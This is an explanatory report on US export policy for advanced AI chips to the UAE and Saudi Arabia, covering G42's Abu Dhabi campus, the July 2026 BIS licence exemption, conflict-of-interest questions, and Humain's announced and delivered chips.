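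The Commerce Department also promoted the location because nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Shorter distances reduce delays. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi and 13,000 from Virginia, so a signal sent from Mumbai through optical fibre takes at least 20 milliseconds for the round trip to Abu Dhabi and 130 to Virginia. A chatbot often needs several seconds to write an answer, so few users would notice a difference of a tenth of a second. The difference matters more for voice assistants and for agents that exchange many short messages, but for most services power is a better reason to build in Abu Dhabi.

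The US government's broader aim was to make American technology the standard in countries that might otherwise buy from China. Soliman expects other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia to copy the UAE's arrangement. Saudi Arabia could, but most countries in East Africa and South Asia lack both a large surplus of power and hundreds of billions of dollars to invest in the United States, so they are more likely to rent computing power from Abu Dhabi than to build a similar campus.

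### Abu Dhabi's plans for an economy after oil

The UAE wants an industry that will still earn money when oil no longer does. In *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, Al Otaiba (2026), the country's ambassador in Washington, compared its AI partnerships to its recent departure from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, after nearly 60 years. He said energy now accounts for less than a quarter of the UAE's GDP. That figure covers all seven emirates, but Abu Dhabi, which has nearly all the oil and is paying for most of the AI programme, depends on oil far more than the country as a whole.

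A data centre is in some ways a natural business for an energy exporter. Electricity is hard to send overseas, but a country can use it to run AI models and sell their output abroad. The UAE must sell abroad because its 11 million people could not use the full capacity of 1.75 million chips. According to the South China Morning Post, the other parts of the strategy are investments in leading US technology companies and language models for markets that ChatGPT and similar products serve poorly.

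Data centres will not replace oil as an employer, and it will be a long time before they replace it as a source of public revenue. They need few staff once they are running, and much of the money spent on them goes to Nvidia for chips that lose value within a few years. If American companies own four-fifths of the chips, they will also earn most of the profit from selling AI services, and G42's income will be closer to rent. The government probably hopes that local companies and researchers will benefit from so much computing power nearby, as Dubai's businesses did from its port and airline.

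If the plan works, Abu Dhabi also gains security, because the US has a stronger reason to defend a country where its largest companies keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment. But the same equipment makes the country a more attractive target for America's enemies, as the UAE learned in 2026.

### How the US would know about misuse

The agreement depends on US officials being able to see who uses the chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". According to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), he said this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. Al Otaiba says both governments also oversee the "Regulated Technology Environment", the UAE's system for securing advanced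 technology, which he considers a gold standard.

A monitoring system of this kind could detect remote access, which an inspector counting servers would miss, but it would have to record each customer's identity and how much computing power the customer used. The weakness is that G42 would build the system that monitors its own activity. US officials would have to trust the company if they saw only the records it sent them, but they could check those records if they had direct access to the machines' logs.

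The Senate Democrats raise a similar objection to the "Assurance Compute Framework", which G42 announced in February 2026 as part of Pax Silica, the State Department's supply chain group. They argue that G42 could use its ownership of the framework to write standards that suit its own chip purchases. That risk is smaller if BIS sets its own conditions and treats the framework as only one way to meet them.

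### From the framework to the first chips

In June 2025 Reuters reported that the campus deal was far from final. American officials had still not settled how to keep the chips from China, and they also wanted Emirati investment. Bloomberg reported in October that the Commerce Department had approved the first sales after the UAE made plans to invest in the United States, and that the approvals did not include G42.

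In September 2025, Microsoft became the first company to get licences for the UAE under Trump. They covered GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft did not give the number of GB300s, but one has about 12 times the TPP of an A100 and is about eight times as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the licences were probably for 5,000 to 7,500 GB300s. Those need only about 14 to 21 megawatts. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* reported that Microsoft's computing power in the country would nearly triple, but by Microsoft's own figures it would almost quadruple.

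These licences were low-risk for the US government because an American company would own and run the chips. Microsoft had followed American security conditions in the UAE under earlier licences. It planned to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and the end of the decade, including its investment in G42. It described the approval as a first step towards letting Emirati companies buy chips themselves.

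On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was still discussing these with the companies when the department announced the approval, which may help to explain why G42 waited almost six months for a delivery.

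The approved chips amounted to about a third of G42's reported share for a single year, enough to fill between a third and a half of the campus's first 200 megawatts. G42 or its American partners would need further permission to fill the rest. Limiting the first sale let the US government see how G42 handled the chips before approving more, and gave the UAE a continuing reason to meet its investment promises.

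A joint working group of US and Emirati officials first met in March 2026, ten months after the framework. On 8 May Al Otaiba announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that more were on the way. He did not say how many had arrived or who had received them. They were the first under the 2025 agreement, but Microsoft already had thousands in the country. In July, before the first phase was complete, the US dropped the licence requirement for G42 and other named buyers in the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*).

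### The first 200 megawatts

Construction kept fairly close to schedule, despite a war that began in February 2026. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that workers had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete by December 2025. The first phase was due for completion in the third quarter of 2026 but did not open then. On 8 December 2026 Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was preparing to start the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

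The site is now in commissioning, when engineers test the power supply, cooling and networks under heavy loads before customers use them. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) confirmed on 9 December that commissioning had begun. The buildings are therefore complete, but OpenAI has not announced that it is running models there. If commissioning goes well, some capacity could start operating before the end of the year, as the companies promised in 2025. Large sites usually open in stages, so the full 200 megawatts may take longer.

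Official figures for the first phase vary. In *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the UAE Embassy promises 500 megawatts in 2026, but the ambassador has spoken of 200. Middle East AI News gives 250 megawatts and mentions officials' estimates of 300 and 500. Some of these totals may include other sites, such as the 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna is about to hand over in Ajman, another emirate. The completed buildings support the lowest figure, 200 megawatts, which is 4 per cent of the planned campus.

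### Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial

While the two governments were negotiating over chips, Aryam Investment 1, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, owned 49 per cent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched the business in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, a property developer who later became Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Aryam agreed to pay about $500 million for its stake on 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration. The Senate Democrats, citing the Wall Street Journal, say that at least $187 million went to Trump family companies up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family.

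The deal remained secret until the Journal revealed it in January 2026. By then Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, had joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, was advising World Liberty on strategy while keeping his job at G42.

The family gained from a second Emirati deal in May 2025. World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. A stablecoin is a digital token that the issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. Until someone redeems it, the issuer can earn interest on the dollars it received. At 4 per cent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated that about $30 million of this would go to the Trump family.

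Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee argue that these payments may have swayed policy. The Biden administration had hesitated to sell G42 large numbers of chips because China might get access to Emirati data centres. Within four months of the World Liberty purchase, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and agreed on the campus. Six months after that, it approved chips for G42.

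The White House denies any conflict of interest and says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. After the Journal's article, Trump told reporters that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. World Liberty said that the deal had nothing to do with chips and that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in it.

This reply is incomplete because Trump still has a financial interest in the company even though his children run the trust, and his family can tell him about the company's investors at any time. Trump's statement that he did not know also does not address the question about Witkoff, whose family also received money and who discussed a possible chip factory with MGX while he was the president's envoy.

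There are also good reasons to think the administration might have approved the chips anyway. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had all opposed the Diffusion Rule's caps, and Trump loosened chip sales to several countries, including China. G42's Saudi rival Humain, which had no known stake in World Liberty, got permission for the same number of chips on the same day in November 2025. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Trump family has property deals in Saudi Arabia too. If the Emirati money bought special treatment, it did not put G42 ahead of Humain in those approvals, which came ten months after the purchase.

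The purchase can't explain why the US first became willing to deal with G42, because the company had cut ties with Huawei and signed its agreement with Microsoft before Trump was elected. The purchase could still have made the 2025 offer larger or the security conditions lighter, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether it did. Investigators would need the negotiators' messages, or testimony from the officials who advised them, to learn whether anyone overruled security advice and why. The Democrats who wrote the report were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas on their own.

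## The July 2026 rule that freed named UAE buyers from licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped requiring licences for AI chip sales to the Emirati company G42 on 10 July 2026, less than eight months after approving its first 35,000 chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, allows the UAE government, G42, its Emirati cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies to import any number of AI chips into the country without a licence. All other buyers there still need one. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

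### A new country group and an old licence requirement

The UAE had needed licences for AI chips because it was in country group D:4, which covers missile technology concerns. The rule moved it from D:4 and D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons, to A:5, which consists mostly of NATO members and other allies. The licence requirement does not apply to A:5 countries, so the move would normally have ended it for every buyer in the UAE.

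BIS kept the licence requirement by making the UAE an exception. For the weaker data centre chips, it wrote the country's name into the regulation next to the D groups. For the most powerful chips, it said it would keep enforcing the worldwide licence requirement from Biden's Diffusion Rule in the UAE, except for approved buyers. That requirement was still in the regulations, but BIS had stopped enforcing it in most countries. BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November, but presumably kept this part in some form, because otherwise the list of approved buyers would have little purpose.

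The UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). These regimes are groups of states that agree on common lists of weapons and related technology to control. BIS trusts most A:5 countries as a whole. But it vets buyers in the UAE one by one, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026).

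Membership of A:5 also allows exports under Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), one of the broadest licence exceptions. It covers some military goods, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, nuclear power and chip packaging. In the UAE, only buyers that BIS has approved for STA can receive goods under it, and the exporter must still meet STA's conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping.

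The UAE's removal from the D groups opened several smaller licence exceptions that do not depend on the list. BIS gives the example of a drone sent temporarily to a trade show in the UAE. Squire Patton Boggs's conclusion that a company missing from the list "gains nothing" from the new country group is therefore true for AI chips and STA, but not for these smaller exceptions. Emirati government bodies also seem to have become eligible for some hacking and surveillance tools under an exception for cybersecurity products, which BIS did not mention.

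### Who is on the list

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Eligible for STA | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No date set |
| MGX | No, but BIS promises to favour applications | No | Not applicable |
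| All others | No | No | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies does not cover state-owned corporations or an agency's contractors and grantees. Much of Abu Dhabi's economy is in state-owned companies, so this leaves out some of the largest potential buyers, including Mubadala and the telecoms company e&. Anthropic and Nvidia are not on the American part of the list.

The American companies' approval automatically covers their subsidiaries. The G42 entry names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 has its own entry. Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the campus, is not listed. It may not need to be if the chips in its buildings go to G42, OpenAI or Oracle, but a shipment to Khazna itself would probably require a licence.

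BIS expects to receive about 50 fewer licence applications a year and estimates that this will save exporters $950 in paperwork costs. Neither figure is a good measure of the rule's importance, because one application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

### Three shipments under the rule

Suppose an exporter has three orders from the UAE, each for 1,000 GB300s, which would need about 3 megawatts of power.

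The first order is from a government ministry. The exporter does not need a licence, but it must check that the ministry will receive the chips and that every end user is also on the list. A dealer can buy the chips on the ministry's behalf without being listed. If the ministry planned to hand the chips to a state-owned arms manufacturer, the exporter would need a licence.

The second order is from G42. The exporter can ship without a licence until 6 April 2027, and G42 can order as many more as it likes. However, approval does not override the controls in part 744 of the export regulations, which deal with dangerous uses and users. For example, an exporter who knows that chips are meant for a nuclear weapons programme needs a licence whoever the buyer is. G42 also can't get thermal imaging cameras under STA to guard its data centre, although Microsoft's subsidiary in the UAE can.

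The third comes from a private bank in Dubai that is not on the list. The exporter must apply for a licence, as it would have before July. The bank could instead ask BIS to add it to the list, or rent computing power from G42 or Microsoft. If the buyer were a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary, it would also come under the separate requirement, confirmed by BIS in May, for companies with a Chinese parent.

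The rule requires all "end users" to be on the list but does not directly specify whether that includes customers who rent computing power. A bank that runs its software on G42's chips is using them in the ordinary sense. But if renters counted, G42 could serve only the government and a handful of American companies with these chips, which would make little sense for a cloud business. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so it probably does not count renters as end users. In that case, a check of the end users would not cover G42's cloud customers, whether they are banks in Dubai or AI developers in Shanghai.

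### What G42 has to do by April 2027

In its explanation of the rule, BIS writes that G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, or apply for fresh approval. Some law firms' summaries give a different date. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives 10 April.

The binding text makes the approval expire on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS" and does not mention becoming American. G42 could therefore lose its approval even after changing its ownership if BIS issued no notice, or keep it without changing anything if BIS issued one.

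The rule does not define a US company either. On the loosest reading, it would be any company incorporated in the United States. G42 could meet that definition by creating a Delaware holding company while Abu Dhabi kept every share, which would improve American oversight only a little. BIS applies a stricter test to Chinese companies, based on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Under that test, G42 would need an American parent or would have to move its group headquarters to the United States.

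A third possibility is majority American ownership. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) mentions a reported Emirati promise to turn G42 into an American company owned mostly by Americans. Abu Dhabi could still keep control, because companies can sell shares with few or no votes, as Cerebras did when selling to G42. American investors could then own most of G42's shares while Sheikh Tahnoon chose its directors.

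By September 2026 G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment on the talks. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own shares, but so does Mubadala, and the US government evidently did not consider the American stakes enough.

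Transferring real control of G42 to Americans would be a lot to ask of Abu Dhabi, because G42 is its national AI company, works closely with the government and has the UAE's national security adviser as its chairman. If Americans did control G42, it could also buy a stake in a chip designer such as Cerebras without a review by CFIUS, the US committee on foreign investment. A new company in the United States that owned only the chips and data centres might suit both governments better, because Abu Dhabi could keep the rest of G42.

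American ownership would make it politically harder for BIS to remove G42 from its list, which is probably as much security as G42 can get. TNW goes too far in arguing that such ownership would turn a licence into a property right that G42 would never need to renew. The eight American companies' listings have no expiry date, but BIS can change that list too.

### The 30-day route and the promise to MGX

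Other companies in the UAE can apply for approval by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The secretary can approve an applicant for AI chips, for STA or for both. BIS notifies the company within another five days and, if it is approved, begins adding it to the list. BIS weighs US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's ability to follow export rules and record of doing so.

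The procedure is fast for such a large permission. An ordinary licence covers a stated quantity, but the rule doesn't limit how many chips an approved company can buy. The Defense and Energy departments can review ordinary licence applications, but the rule gives them no role in these decisions. It also doesn't specify what happens if the secretary misses the deadline.

G42 can use the same route. If it applies by the start of March 2027, it should get an answer before its approval expires. If the answer is yes, it could keep buying chips as an Emirati company, so the demand that it become an American company is weaker than it first appears.

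MGX is not on the list, but BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the fund for chips and servers going to the UAE. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that this is a single sentence in a 17-page document. The sentence is in the explanation rather than the regulation itself, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so exporters still have to apply for each sale and BIS has to review it.

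It is hard to tell how much the promise is worth. BIS had already presumed in 2023 that it would approve most Gulf applications, but large orders still waited for months. A published promise to one company may do more to discourage officials from objecting. The promise is also broadly worded, because an application can "involve" MGX even if the fund has only invested in the data centre. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule, pointing out that Sheikh Tahnoon, who is behind both G42 and MGX, had bought into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

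### A possible exemption for Emirati investors

The rule could also reduce the number of investments that Emirati buyers have to report to CFIUS. CFIUS requires a filing when a company's critical technology would need an export authorisation to reach the investor, unless the investor could receive that technology under STA.

Egan and colleagues write that companies added to the list will have fewer mandatory filings. Morgan Lewis specifies that only buyers approved for STA get this benefit. The only Emirati buyers with that approval are government agencies. G42 is approved only for chips, and MGX and Mubadala are not on the list. Mubadala would also still have to file for a large stake because the government owns it. The exemption will matter more if BIS later approves an Emirati fund for STA.

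### BIS's case for the change

BIS gives the UAE's military help as one of its main reasons for the rule. The Biden administration had named the country a "Major Defense Partner" in September 2024, a status only India shared at the time. BIS adds that the UAE played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. TNW cites the newspaper as reporting that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

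The UAE took serious risks in that war, and its help is a good reason to sell it drones and air defence equipment. That help is a weaker reason to sell it AI chips, because the UAE can fight Iran and still let its companies do business with China, its largest trading partner.

The second reason is the UAE's investment in the United States, which BIS describes as foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion". That is nearly twice the UAE's annual economic output, so the figure presumably includes shares and bonds owned by its sovereign wealth funds, although official statistics count an investment as direct only if the investor holds at least 10 per cent of the company.

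BIS also wrote in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise to match the Abu Dhabi campus with AI investment in the United States. The rule does not make this a condition, so if the UAE fell behind, its buyers would keep their approval until BIS decided to remove them.

BIS's third reason is the UAE's own export control system, which it calls a regional leader. BIS has an export control officer in the country who works with the Emirati authorities. But BIS acknowledges in the same passage that smuggling networks could exploit the UAE's new status and its busy ports. It has also blacklisted dozens of UAE-based companies, many for supplying Iran or Russia. Given this mixed record, vetting individual buyers makes more sense than trusting the whole country.

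### Whether Chinese customers can get in

The main argument against the rule, made in Just Security, is that it removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE. BIS had set those limits as conditions of the licences that the named buyers no longer need.

This was correct in July. The Commerce Department had attached security and reporting requirements to G42's first 35,000 chips, and the new rule contains no equivalent for approved buyers. US export regulations generally release a buyer from licence conditions once it can receive the same goods without a licence, so the requirements on those 35,000 chips have probably lapsed too, unless G42 also accepted them in a separate agreement.

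The remaining controls in part 744, which lawyers emphasise, did little to fill this gap at first. They could stop a sale if the exporter knew that a Chinese weapons laboratory would use the chips, but they usually did not cover a Chinese company renting computing power for an ordinary chatbot. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls on China, had already argued in June that the government needed controls it could enforce more clearly. Exporters had disagreed for a year about whether Chinese subsidiaries needed licences.

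BIS closed much of the gap with its November rule on remote access, which requires a licence for a data centre's chips if the centre supplies Chinese companies with computing power above a certain amount. G42's approval covers only the ordinary licence requirement for AI chips, so it should not exempt the company from the new requirement.

The November rule still gives the US government less oversight than a good licence condition could. A licence can require the operator to name its customers, keep logs and admit inspectors, and BIS can check the answers before it approves the next shipment. The November rule depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre that someone else runs. A Chinese developer could hide its identity by using a company registered in another country, and smaller customers are below the limit.

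The new rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, sees a gap in BIS's legal authority over remote access. The paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports a bill to close it. IAPS also warns that the Senate's version is too narrow, because it covers customers who rent bare machines but not those who train the same model through a managed service. BIS did not face this gap in authority with licences, because buyers had to accept the conditions to get the chips.

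Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His argument has some basis, because in February G42 announced its own system for controlling American chips, which Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* (2026) describes as an attempt to reassure Washington. But the July rule does not require G42 to run that system or to show anyone the results. G42 has a strong reason to keep it running until April, when it needs BIS's approval again, and a weaker one after that if the new approval has no end date.

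### The security of model weights

Just Security also warns that model weights may become harder to protect from theft, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

With the July rule, the US gave up the chance to require security measures through chip licences. If OpenAI runs its best models in Abu Dhabi, for instance, BIS can no longer use the chip licence to demand that guards, locks and software meet a certain standard. The rule did not remove an active control on model weights. The Diffusion Rule had created one, but BIS had not enforced it since May 2025.

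BIS did ask for such measures when it opened a path for H200 sales to China in January. According to the law firm Fenwick, a company renting out those chips must physically secure the site where they are kept. The exporter must also verify that buyers will not pass model weights trained with the chips to users BIS doesn't know about. BIS has good reason to trust Microsoft or OpenAI more than a Chinese buyer, but it is still odd that approved buyers in the UAE can get much more powerful chips without either requirement.

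In practice, much of the protection will come from the American companies. OpenAI has spent billions of dollars on its models and does not want them stolen. But if China obtained a leading model, the United States could also lose some of its military and economic advantage, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to spend money on preventing that. The companies will also rely on buildings and staff that G42 provides, which makes independent checks of the site more important.

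### How much leverage the US has left

Critics argue that the United States gave away its control over computing power and got very little for it. Just Security sees no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The rule's text supports this, since it lists what the UAE had already done and repeats promises from 2025. BIS would reply that the UAE had already earned the exemption by helping in the war. Rewarding past help may encourage other partners to help, but it does not oblige the UAE to do anything more.

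The possible sale of G42 is the only large concession still under discussion. If Americans gained real control of the company, US courts and regulators could reach its managers and records directly. That would be more valuable than most licence conditions. The critics' judgement will look too harsh if Americans do gain that control, and about right if G42 only registers a holding company in Delaware.

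Just Security also writes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips. The rule allows this, but G42 could not use that many before its approval expires. The first phase of the campus has power for 70,000 to 100,000 GB300s, and some of those will belong to American companies. G42 could stockpile chips for later phases, although they would lose value in storage and Nvidia has plenty of other customers.

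BIS can also shorten or end any approval. Squire Patton Boggs points out that the arrangement is administrative, so the government can revise it quickly without asking Congress. A new president could take G42 off the list or demand new terms for staying on it. Freifeld quotes a former Commerce Department official who thinks the rule ended the internal debate over companies like G42. It has ended the debate over individual shipments, but officials will have to decide again on G42 as a whole by April 2027.

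Removing a company from the list would have a limited effect on the chips it already owned. The licence requirement applies when someone exports chips to the UAE, re-exports them or transfers them within the country. If G42's approval lapsed, it would need permission to buy more chips or to sell its old ones to an unlisted Emirati firm, but it could keep running the ones in its data centres. The US government's leverage over G42 comes mostly from the company's need for newer chips, and that leverage shrinks with each large shipment that arrives before the deadline.

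## Saudi Arabia's Humain: chips promised and chips delivered

On 19 November 2025 Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company, announced a plan to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years. Hours later the US government approved the equivalent of 35,000. By late 2026 Humain had AMD chips running for customers, but the number of Nvidia chips it had received was not public. Saudi buyers still needed licences that G42 had not needed since July.

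### What Humain is for

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), which launched Humain, now shares ownership of it with the state oil company, Aramco. Abdel Azim (2026) reported in November that Aramco is acquiring 49 per cent and the PIF is keeping 51 per cent. Aramco is contributing $2.6 billion in cash, along with AI, computing and digital assets.

Humain's main business is selling compute, much of it to foreign companies. Like Abu Dhabi, Riyadh wants an export that uses its land and cheap energy but doesn't depend on the oil price. According to Semafor, it aims to be the world's third-largest AI hub, after the United States and China. In September 2026 Humain's target was 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, and by November it was 3 gigawatts. All of Saudi Arabia's data centres together had a capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

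Humain also develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model, and a chat app based on it. HUMAIN (2025) puts the potential audience at more than 400 million Arabic speakers. American models already handle Arabic, so the app will have to compete on dialects, local knowledge or price. Governments and banks may care more about where their data is stored, and Humain promises to let them control this. The French AI developer Mistral announced in August 2026 that it would work with Humain on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run under its own control (Mistral, 2026).

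### The Strategic AI Partnership

The US and Saudi foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025. The State Department's *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the supply of advanced chips and "high-value investments between the two countries" as parts of the partnership but gives no quantities for either. Kelley reported in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement* that the White House had no further details to offer.

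Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* reports that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would ease chip exports to the Gulf only alongside agreements on Gulf investment in the United States. The partnership was meant to meet that condition for Saudi Arabia.

During the same visit the crown prince raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). That is more than the PIF's total assets of about $900 billion, many of which are tied up in Saudi projects. The pledge covers infrastructure, technology and industry in general, and the fact sheet gives no deadline. The UAE's promise to match its campus with equally large data centres in the United States is easier to check, because outsiders can at least compare the sites' capacity in megawatts.

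Humain's own American investments are much smaller. It led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, and put $3 billion into xAI. It also plans to build data centres in the United States with Global AI, an American company. The 600,000 chips include those for these sites, and chips that stay in the United States don't need an export licence. Humain has not said how many of the 600,000 would go to each country.

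### What Humain has announced, and what is running

| Date | Announcement or approval | Chips | Power | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First Nvidia order | 18,000 GB300s | About 50 MW | No public delivery count |
| May 2025 | Venture with AMD, later joined by Cisco | Not stated | 100 MW by early 2026 | Some chips running, quantity not stated |
| 19 November 2025 | Nvidia plan for Saudi Arabia and the US | Up to 600,000 in three years | Not stated | Two years left |
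| 19 November 2025 | US export approval | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | 70 to 100 MW | Further exports need new approvals |
| 19 November 2025 | Site with xAI | 18,000 GB300s in the first cluster | More than 500 MW | Planned |
| 19 November 2025 | Amazon's "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 | Not stated | Planned |
| 22 October 2026 | Nvidia programme, first phase | About 6,000 B300s | 14 MW | Installation due to begin by the end of 2026 |
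| 22 October 2026 | Nvidia programme, second phase | About 21,000 Vera Rubins | 70 MW | Due in mid-2027, final agreements pending |

These figures can't be added up, because several announcements cover the same chips. NVIDIA announced the 18,000 GB300s in May 2025 as the first phase of a plan for several hundred thousand chips over five years. CairoScene's *Humain to Import 18,000 Nvidia AI Chips for New Data Centres* reported that the same number would go to 100-megawatt sites in Riyadh and Dammam, both due to open in early 2026. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the two sites could hold 70,000. In November Humain presented the 18,000 again, this time as the first cluster of its partnership with xAI.

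The companies also sometimes describe the same deal differently. When Humain announced the Riyadh AI Zone, it promised 150,000 Nvidia chips. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) gave the same total but counted Amazon's own Trainium chips in it. Humain announced 600,000 chips over three years, but Semafor reported that the company expected to need 400,000 over four. The planned American sites might explain the gap.

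The clearest delivery so far is from AMD. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers, but did not give the number of systems or their power. The original schedule called for 100 megawatts by early 2026 and another 50 each quarter, for a total of about 250 megawatts by the end of the year. The next expansion, of up to 250 megawatts, is now due to start operating in the second half of 2027.

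The October 2026 programme is more specific than the earlier Nvidia plans. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives completion dates of June 2027 for an American customer's share of the second phase and July or August for Humain's share. It also notes that Humain has not said whether the 27,000 chips count towards its earlier targets. If they do, then a year into a three-year plan they make up less than 5 per cent of the 600,000.

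The second phase will probably need new US approval. Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at 35,000 to 50,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, depending on the task, compared with about 15,000 for a GB300. By that measure, 21,000 Rubins equal 49,000 to 70,000 GB300s, more than the US approved in total in November 2025.

Construction is also at an early stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that building had begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported in October that Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh. With no contractor at that point, the Riyadh site is unlikely to hold many chips before 2028.

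### Who will use the computing power

Most of Humain's announced customers are foreign. Luma AI agreed to take the first 100 megawatts of the AMD venture. In the 70-megawatt second phase of the October programme, an unnamed American company gets 50 megawatts and Humain's own cloud service gets 20. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes a preliminary agreement for Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, to take up to half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon.

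Some of these customers are spending money that came from Humain. Building 100 megawatts costs about $3.8 billion at the rate Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi, or $760 million a year if Humain spreads the cost over five years. Luma's $900 million round would cover little more than a year of that, not counting electricity and staff. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will back only companies that commit to using Saudi data centres or employing people in the country.

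The arrangement could still make sense if Luma grows and its shares gain value. But a contract with a company that Humain finances is weak evidence that independent customers would pay the same price. The agreement with Nebius and the 50-megawatt contract would be better evidence once the companies sign final terms, provided Humain has not also invested in the American customer.

Local demand is less evident. In August, Humain and AMD began selling a small ready-made system for Saudi businesses. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) describes it as a product for companies at an early stage of adopting AI. Such companies don't need hundreds of megawatts of computing capacity. Aramco is the main exception, since it already uses AI in its oil and gas operations and plans to run more of it on Humain's computers.

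Humain could fill its data centres even with little local demand, because compute is scarce worldwide. But Saudi Arabia would then earn mostly rent from the chips and gain few of the new companies and skilled jobs that the government wants from AI.

### Where the money will come from

Humain has so far relied mainly on the PIF, which is now telling its companies to ask it for less money. Kurt Davis Jr of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that Humain plans to list its shares partly because of that pressure. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, wants listings in Riyadh and New York by 2029. Davis warned that investors would be buying into a company that is still building, with most of its spending still to come.

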